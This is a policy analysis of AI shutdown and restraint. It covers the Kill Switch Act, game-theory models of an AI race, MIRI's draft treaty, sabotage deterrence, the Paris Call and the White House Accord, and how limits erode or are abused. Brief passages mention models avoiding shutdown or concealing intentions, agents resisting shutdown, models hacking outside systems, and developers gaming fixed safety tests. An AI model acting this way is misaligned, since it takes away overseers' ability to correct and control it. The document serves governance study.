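China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI give regulators fairly direct power over AI services offered to the public. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. Providers must also limit or cut off users who break the law. The government wrote these rules mainly to control illegal content, and they exempt AI that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. This leaves much the same gap for internal models as Lieu's bill does. China's emergency plan covers AI security incidents more broadly, but that doesn't establish who can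 order a company to stop a particular model.

### Who decides, what stops and on what evidence?

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier argue in Lawfare that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who gives a shutdown order, what it switches off and when it is justified. Lieu's bill is clearer about who gives the order than this criticism suggests, because it names the Secretary. The confusion would come from having several such laws. If California ordered a model shut down and the federal government wanted it running to defend against a cyberattack, the company would need to know which government to obey.

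The criticism is stronger when applied to what an order would shut down. Lieu's bill covers both AI systems and products that incorporate them. If an agent built by a software firm misbehaved, the Secretary might order that firm to stop its agent, or order the developer of the underlying model to withdraw it from every customer. The proportionality requirement favours the narrower order, but officials in a hurry may not know whether the fault is in the agent or the model.

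The rules on evidence are the weakest part. The Secretary only has to "determine" that an incident has occurred, and the bill doesn't specify how sure the Secretary must be. Deaths and financial damage are fairly easy to establish, but concealment of an "intention" is not, because researchers who study models' written reasoning still disagree about why models avoid shutdown. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline and exempts companies' nonpublic information from disclosure laws, so outsiders could find it hard to judge whether an order was reasonable.

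CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* raises a different objection, that a compulsory off switch is a deliberate weakness which attackers will try to use. It also warns that foreign customers may avoid American AI if Washington can turn it off. The security objection is less convincing for models on a company's own servers, because the company can already switch those off and has to protect its controls anyway. It would be more serious if the department's rules required a switch inside a bank's or power station's equipment. The bill also has no procedure for checking that an order is genuine, and a forged one could do a lot of damage.

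The warning about foreign customers is stronger. June's order cut off everyone's access to two models, including that of foreign companies that had done nothing wrong. But Washington issued the order without the Kill Switch Act, so rejecting the bill wouldn't remove the risk. A law with milder options and a way to challenge orders in court might reassure customers more than the present arrangement does.

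Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks lawmakers should require monitoring instead, because AI can't yet seize computers and resist shutdown by itself. But an official who receives an alarming report still needs the power to act on it.

### Why the sponsors want a law

The sponsors mainly argue that companies have no legal duty to keep a working off switch. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, as saying that no law guarantees developers can shut down a system that gets out of control. Voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord that companies signed in September, don't fill this gap, because a company can abandon them when they become expensive to keep. Becerra makes the same case in California, where he wants "verification, not pinky promises".

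Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. This is some evidence that the requirement would be popular, but voters could support it without agreeing that the Secretary of Homeland Security should control the shutdown capability.

Lieu compares his bill to the government's powers to recall food, toys and cars, a good comparison that also shows how he could improve the bill. Before the Food and Drug Administration can order a food recall, it must find a reasonable probability that the food is contaminated or mislabelled and would cause serious illness or death. It must normally let the company recall the food voluntarily first, and if it then orders a halt to sales, it must offer a hearing within two days. Lieu's bill has no such standard of evidence and no right to a hearing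 before the shutdown order is reviewed. An AI company may have to stop faster than a food company, but it could still have a hearing two days later, with the model switched off in the meantime.

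## Would restraint hold between rival companies and countries?

A shutdown order from Washington binds only the companies that American law can reach, so their foreign rivals can carry on. A company or country thinking of limiting its own AI therefore has to guess what the others will do.

### A race with two players

Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to race towards a dangerous kind of AI or hold back. In each pair of numbers below, the first shows how good the outcome is for A and the second how good it is for B.

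| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A by one point either way, and B is in the same position. In a single round, both countries race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

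An agreement with inspections can change the result. If a country that races has a probability q of being caught and then loses F points, racing gains it 1 point but costs it q × F on average. Holding back is at least as good if

q × F ≥ 1.

If inspectors catch half of all cheats, deterring cheating takes a penalty of 2 points, and if they catch a tenth, it takes a penalty of 10. If either the catch rate or the penalty is zero, the agreement fails however large the other is.

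Countries that face the same choice repeatedly can also punish each other by racing in later rounds. Suppose there is always a probability d of another round, and each country holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Holding back is worth 3 / (1 − d) in total. Racing is worth 4 now and 1 in each later round, or 4 + d / (1 − d) in total. Holding back is at least as good if d is at least one third. If both countries know that this round is the last, d is zero and both race.

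A decisive lead in AI would have the same effect as a last round, because the loser could no longer catch up or retaliate. With d at 90%, holding back is worth 30 and racing is worth 13. Suppose a side that races alone has a probability w of gaining a decisive lead, after which it gets 4 in every round. Racing is then worth 13 + 27w, which exceeds 30 when w is above 63%. If the winner got 10 in every later round, the threshold would be only 21%. Cooperation might therefore end, even after years of success, once a decisive lead became likely enough.

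These numbers are based on the assumption that winning the race is good for the winner. Suppose any race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe worth −10 to both countries. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, which is less than the 3 each country gets if both hold back. Each country would want to hold back if it were sure the other would, but would still race if the other raced. Countries in this position need reassurance that the other will hold back more than they need the threat of punishment, so it matters a great deal whether their leaders believe the danger is real.

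Companies face a similar choice, and their leaders disagree about it. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers, and an agreement with its competitors might break competition law. A government can solve both problems by imposing the same limit on every company in the country, but no government can impose a limit on both the United States and China.

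### Four scenarios, and the case for a halt capability

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI (Barnett and Scher, 2025), describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries jointly build the means to stop dangerous development and probably use it at some point. In "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and control everyone else's AI. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with companies making most decisions. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep one another's AI weak by threatening to wreck any project that goes too far.

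| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are MIRI's own judgements, and those in the first row depend on the halt working. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that the halt would be hard to carry out, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy.

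MIRI believes a halt to AI development might have to last for decades, but it would first build the ability to stop it. People who disagree about whether to halt development can still agree that halting it should be possible. The necessary laws, inspectors and chip records could take years to put in place, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda warns that a disaster might come without any smaller accident to alert governments. The ability to halt AI would also help against terrorists who wanted to misuse it.

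According to openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the political will for strict limits doesn't exist yet. He also said that building an off switch wouldn't mean shutting down all AI development.

This is a good argument, because a country can count chips and train inspectors without falling behind its rivals. Its weakness is that MIRI openly wants to use the halt capability once it exists, which gives a government that expects to lose from a halt a reason to obstruct even the preparations.

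### What MIRI's draft treaty would require

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft a moratorium, borrowing from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a much more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members, and either country could veto any decision. A technical body would handle the daily work.

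The **limits on training** depend on how many calculations a training run uses.

| Calculations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10^23, to retrain a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

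Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored site. At full capacity, 16 H100s need about a week to do 10^22 calculations and about two years to do 10^24, so a secret training run on a legal cluster would be very slow. The ban on training would cover models of a kind that is already ordinary, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 calculations. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones that large.

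Restricted research would include better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across many scattered sites, and better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Without these restrictions, more efficient algorithms would soon make the limits on training useless. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. They also point to a 1990s programme that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

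Both parts of the draft have quickly become outdated. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to advance AI research much, and they acknowledged that controlling what finished models do would require more invasive measures. Finished models now do much of the research at companies such as Anthropic. Interviewing 5,000 people also reveals less when each of them can direct hundreds of agents.

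**Inspection** would start with a register of large chip clusters. Countries would have 120 days to move their clusters into declared sites and list them, and would update the list every 90 days. The hardware checks would be the kind that chip tracking already requires. If a member suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval.

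That approval must be unanimous, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it. But no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely heavily on their own spies and satellites. They also propose protecting whistleblowers and offering them asylum.

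**Enforcement** would begin with a complaint, which the accused country would have five days to answer. The council could then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a dangerous project, including hacking it, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was over, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. A country that never signed could also be a target, and it would have made no promise not to retaliate.

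The United States and China could each use their veto to block a guilty finding against themselves, so the penalty in the formula above would have to come from the other country's own sanctions or attacks. The treaty would improve their chances of catching each other's violations, but it would do much less to determine how the other country responded.

**Withdrawal** would take 12 months. A departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and other members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Few countries would give up their chips and equipment if they were leaving to race. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions didn't stop its programme. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as letting the United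 States and China each hold a switch that could permanently disable the other's chips. That would make leaving very damaging, but each country would be trusting its rival with a large part of its economy.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they think countries can restrain each other without a lengthy treaty negotiation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the system would endanger it whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it. Knowing this should deter each side from trying. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual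 assured destruction.

Sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. Spies read the messages of a project's staff.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil a training run, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre or its power station.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy it.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

In the two-player game, if a sabotaged project is worth nothing and sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing alone has an expected value of 4 × (1 − s). This is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once s is above 25%, so deterrence can work even if most attacks would fail. Hendrycks and colleagues think a project would be hard to defend. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building one on the surface, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

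Barnett and Scher mainly doubt that rivals would see a dangerous project in time. Rivals can see one today because training takes many thousands of chips, but better algorithms could let a project fit into an ordinary building. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in a rival's spies. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this. They would protect companies against terrorists and disloyal staff, but they think trying to keep out the most capable governments would be impractical and harmful. If projects become smaller, they suggest inspections by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets.

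It is also unclear what would justify an attack. A missile launch is obvious, but AI research becomes automated gradually, and a company might build a dangerous system simply to make money. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on the steps of escalation and to use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Those measures would help, but agreeing to them would already amount to much of a treaty.

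The threat of sabotage is a weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A country that starts a nuclear war expects to be destroyed, whereas a country whose training run is sabotaged loses months of work and can try again. It may not lose much if it has copies of the weights and its researchers remember what they learned. Hendrycks and colleagues also value covert attacks because such attacks can be mistaken for ordinary bugs, but an attack that nobody recognises delays a project without deterring the next one.

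The worst danger is war. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the risk by relying on hacking rather than missiles and by building data centres far from cities. An attack on a power station could still cut off a hospital's electricity, and the victim might not believe the attacker would stop there.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and because a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be "toothless". MIRI's draft treaty provides for both inspections and force, so only the first objection applies to it. The two plans also overlap, since MIRI would allow sabotage as a last resort, and Hendrycks and colleagues list verification and "joint off-switches" among the ways to make deterrence more stable. Trying inspection first, as MIRI proposes, seems safer, because a country that can inspect a suspicious data centre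 is less likely to attack one by mistake. Deterrence has the advantage of not needing a signed agreement, so countries may end up relying on it if talks fail.

### What governments and companies have accepted

By late 2026, no government had agreed to anything like MIRI's limits. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the head of the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It called for compulsory testing before release and asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when AI crossed a dangerous threshold. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya, but not the United States or China.

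The same month, President Trump and several technology executives signed the White House Accord, which The Brussels Times describes as focused mainly on self-regulation.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies. It added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and left out the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Both lists included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

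Developers that signed promised to build ways to shut down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". This promise covers the unreleased models that the AI Kill Switch Act would leave out. The developers also promised to disclose known risks and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories agreed to share warnings about serious incidents.

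*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the declaration, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. It has no shared limits on risk, no inspectors and no penalties, so a company that broke its promise would risk little beyond embarrassment. The declaration is still useful as a starting point. The Dutch copy lists verification among the urgent priorities, while the first Canadian copy did not, so at least some signatories seem to have wanted more than promises.

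Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. The next day, he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

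A year is enough time to agree on how to test models and report incidents, but probably not on a binding treaty with inspections, unless the US and Chinese governments both want one. Meanwhile, at the pace METR currently measures, AI time horizons would be about ten times as long by the deadline.

### Would a country that held back be overtaken?

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to pause advanced AI development. It goes much further than Lieu's bill and faces the same threat of a veto. It also raises the most common objection to restraint, that if one country holds back, another that doesn't will overtake it.

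The objection that rivals would catch up is strong against a pause by one country. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If only the United States and China paused, the next country might need a couple of years. These are rough estimates from 2025, and a follower might also slow down once it had no newer American models to learn from. Still, six months is far too short to solve the problems that MIRI wants to solve during a halt.

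Rivals have cheated on arms agreements before. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for anyone else. The 1972 treaty banning them had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for nearly two decades. The United States lost little as a result, because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Nuclear weapons might also protect a country that fell behind in AI, unless its rival could use AI to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

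The objection is weaker if the country in front can't control what it builds. Winning the race and then losing control is as disastrous as being overtaken by a rival that loses control. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that leaders may accept a risk of more than 10% rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A government that applied anything like Compton's standard to AI would not race merely because a rival was racing, though it would have good reason to try to stop the rival.

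Many forms of restraint also barely slow AI development. A country doesn't fall behind by keeping a record of its chips, rehearsing a shutdown or making companies report incidents, and it can do all of these before anyone else agrees to. Limits that would slow development more could be conditional. Congress could pass a pause that took effect only when China had accepted the same limit and inspectors could check it, and that ended if either side shut the inspectors out. The United States would then risk falling behind only until it discovered that China was cheating, which might take weeks with good inspections.

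## What would keep restraint from eroding or being abused over time?

Governments and companies would have to keep any limits on AI for years, through elections, funding rounds and changes of leadership. Restraint that everyone has accepted can still fail in five ways:

- **Loosening.** The people who set a limit raise it a little at a time until it no longer restricts anything.
- **Capture.** A regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to watch, often because it relies on them for staff, information or money.
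- **Fading attention.** Nothing goes wrong for a while, so budgets shrink and inspectors stop looking hard.
- **Dependence.** Hospitals, banks and armies rely on AI so heavily that nobody dares to stop it.
- **Abuse.** Whoever holds the controls uses them against rivals or opponents.

Remedies for erosion and abuse can conflict. A limit that is hard to lift is less likely to be loosened, but it is also harder to correct if it is a bad one, and it gives more lasting power to whoever enforces it.

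### Four earlier attempts at restraint

In late 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The pause relied on matching announcements, without a signed agreement or inspections. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 with a long series of tests that it had evidently prepared in secret, and the United States followed two weeks later. President Kennedy said he would never again offer an "uninspected moratorium".

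An AI company's promise to pause has the same weakness, because the company can withdraw it with another announcement. While keeping the promise, it can also prepare to break it by collecting data and improving its algorithms. Cheating would also be harder to spot, because instruments in other countries could pick up a large nuclear explosion, but nothing comparable reveals a new training run in a data centre that was already busy.

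The secret Soviet programme that broke the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention came to light largely through an accident and a defection. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. In 1989, a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme. Governments tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The convention had no permanent staff until 2006, when it got three people. This history is a warning about AI because AI laboratories, like biology laboratories, use the same equipment for harmless and dangerous work, so outsiders may learn little without an insider's help.

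**Gene research** is a more encouraging case. In July 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with precautions, which were stricter for experiments they judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them in 1978. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments, and no known disaster followed.

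The biologists had good reason to loosen the rules. In one experiment in a high-security laboratory, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the result was much less dangerous to mice than the virus. AI developers can't test as cleanly whether a model would seize control if it had the chance. The NIH could also withhold grants from anyone who ignored its guidelines, but the largest AI companies don't need government grants.

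The **Montreal Protocol** of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, became stricter over time. It first required countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Expert panels report at least every four years, and a two-thirds vote can speed up the cuts for every member without a new treaty. Scientists found from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC had risen after 2012, and they traced much of the rise to eastern China. By 2019, emissions had fallen again.

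The protocol also made allowances for people who depended on CFCs. People with asthma needed inhalers that contained them, so countries could apply for temporary exemptions until manufacturers had replacements. American patients lost their old inhalers at the end of 2008 and often paid more for the new ones. A similar rule could let a hospital keep using an otherwise restricted AI system for a fixed time while it looked for a safer one.

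A few companies make most AI chips, as was the case with CFCs. But the chemical companies could make money selling substitutes, and nobody yet sells a safe substitute for the most capable general-purpose AI. Violations of an AI agreement also can't be traced by sampling the air, as CFC emissions can.

### How companies have rewritten their own limits

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, tied stronger models to stricter safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that this system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that model so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic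 may have had good reasons, but changing a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The policy instead has a safety roadmap, risk reports with external review, and recommendations for the whole industry.

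The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post replies that the earlier policy read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have written the condition into it plainly. The critic seems right about the impression the policy gave. The post also concedes that a company can change its own promises, which is the main weakness of company policies.

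OpenAI's policy has moved in a similar direction. Its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked four kinds of danger, including AI's power to persuade people. The April 2025 version moved persuasion to other company policies. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check first that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If every company has a clause like this, one careless competitor could lead all the others to loosen their limits.

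Anthropic issued four more versions of its policy between February and July 2026, each published with the changes marked (Anthropic, 2026). But small changes can add up. If each of ten revisions raised a threshold by 10%, the final threshold would be about 2.6 times the original, so companies should also publish a comparison with the original version.

Changes to a policy can improve it, and outsiders can follow the roadmap's dated goals. Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to become at least as good at finding weaknesses in its filters against chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal in October, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

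On 30 November, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is good evidence that a company can restrain itself without having promised to. But restraint that depends on the current leadership may end under a new chief executive or after a bad year for revenue.

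### What the White House Accord requires

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of protection that it asks of each company:

1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems.
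2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company acts on them.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each company will only "aim to" have its board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

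A company that ignored all this would break no law and face no penalty under the Accord. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The government's AI task force was firmer in October, when it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The government could still embarrass a company that broke its word, or use existing powers meant for other purposes.

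The outside audit could still be valuable, but the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to do it, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that left out the biggest risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the Accord does have these gaps. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or to hold back a model that fails.

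Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Accord but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signers accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Three proposals now in Congress would go much further by giving a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

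### How to keep a regulator independent

A law wouldn't prevent the industry from capturing its regulator. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing had the experts. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation found that the arrangement had created conflicts of interest. An AI regulator will also struggle to hire people who understand the newest models as well as their developers do.

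Industry can weaken a rule before it takes effect. In May 2026, a draft presidential order would have given the government 90 days to review advanced models before release. Trump delayed signing it after objections from people including David Sacks, an investor who had been his AI adviser, and the signed order allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Newsday reports that the reviews are also voluntary. The episode shows who was in a position to influence the decision, but it doesn't prove regulatory capture, because a shorter review has real benefits and companies are entitled to object.

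Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A statute is harder to repeal, though Congress can still underfund a regulator.

**Independent funding** would help with both problems. A 0.1% levy on a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would raise $50 million a year for inspections. The regulator could use the money to hire the auditors itself. Customers would probably bear some of the cost. The law should fix the levy for several years, so that companies couldn't threaten to cut it after a critical report. The regulator should also have no duty to promote the industry. In 1974, Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission largely because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The Commerce Department, which promotes American business, may not be the best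 place for an AI regulator.

**Protected whistleblowers** can reveal what inspectors miss, as Pasechnik did. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised staff a way to report violations anonymously, and the company now also has a policy against retaliation. But an internal channel isn't enough if managers ignore the reports. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models hacked outside systems. Staff therefore need a confidential way to reach a regulator. California's Senate Bill 53 mainly protects employees responsible for managing safety risks, which could leave out an engineer who notices a problem by chance. Wider protection would bring more mistaken reports and some risk of leaked secrets, so the regulator would need staff to check them discreetly.

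**Regular drills** keep attention from fading and also measure how much people depend on AI. Suppose a hospital could manage for a week without AI in one year's drill but only for a day in the next. Officials would know they were losing the power to switch the system off, even if nothing had gone wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki note that handing decisions to AI needn't be permanent if people keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A drill tests whether the first two exist in practice. The drawback is that people work more slowly during the drill.

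### Hard to lift, but not permanent

A limit is less likely to erode if **several parties must agree** to lift it. Suppose each of five independent bodies has a 20% chance of wrongly agreeing to lift a limit that is still needed, and a 20% chance of wrongly refusing to lift one that isn't. If k of the five must agree, the chance that they wrongly lift a needed limit is

P = Σ C(5, j) × 0.2^j × 0.8^(5−j), for j from k to 5,

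where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j bodies out of five.

| Approvals needed | Chance of lifting a needed limit | Chance of keeping an unneeded one |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 20% | 20% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring three of the five bodies to approve a change is less likely than relying on one body to loosen a limit wrongly or to keep an obsolete one. Requiring all five makes wrongful loosening very rare, but an obsolete limit would usually survive, and patients might wait for a medicine that safe AI could have helped to find. These figures depend on the bodies being independent. If one president appointed all five, they might behave more like one body.

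**Scheduled review** gives regular chances to correct mistakes, but the Montreal Protocol's four-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. AI time horizons would grow about 10,000-fold between reviews at their current pace. A better schedule would review the limits whenever AI reached an agreed level of capability, and at least every six months. However, frequent reviews take a lot of staff time and give lobbyists more opportunities.

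Reviews can also become a formality. Under American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, yet presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. Renewing a limit on AI should therefore require new evidence from someone other than the official who wants to keep it. But if a limit lapses when the reviewers can't agree, companies gain from causing a deadlock, so a limit on the most dangerous systems should probably stay in force until the reviewers decide.

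**Stated conditions for ending restraint** would make it easier to accept. Barnett and Scher would end a halt when the field had "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk". That aim is reasonable, but it isn't a usable test because experts disagree about how much confidence is justified. After Asilomar, biologists could cite particular experiments as grounds for easing restraint. For AI, governments might require that several independent teams find flaws deliberately hidden in test models, and that developers repeatedly shut down agents that try to avoid shutdown. Developers could learn to pass any fixed test without making their systems safer, so the teams would have to keep the details of the tests secret and change them often.

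### Who could stop everyone else's AI and keep their own?

None of the four historical agreements gave one body the power to stop everyone else's work. A halt capability might, and whoever controlled it could exempt their own AI. Suppose a government owns 5% of the world's AI compute and stops 90% of the rest. Its share of what is still running becomes

5 / (5 + 9.5) ≈ 34%,

without buying a single chip. If it stopped everything else, its share would be 100%.

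A government in that position could use AI to watch its opponents, win elections unfairly or attack other countries. It might also need fewer officials and soldiers, who can refuse unlawful orders. Barnett and Scher list "authoritarian power grabs" among the dangers of an American national project, and worry about a stable, global authoritarian regime. A more ordinary abuse would be a president citing secret evidence of danger to shut down the AI of a company that had criticised him.

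In September, campaigners asked Trump to publish the rules of his government's voluntary reviews. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. Early access makes sense for safety testing, but if the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government also uses the models for something else. America's spy agencies have the skills to recognise a dangerous model but also have reasons to want one, and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees them, chairs the task force that is putting the Accord into practice.

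Companies could abuse restraint too, for example by withholding their best models from the public while using them internally to extend their lead.

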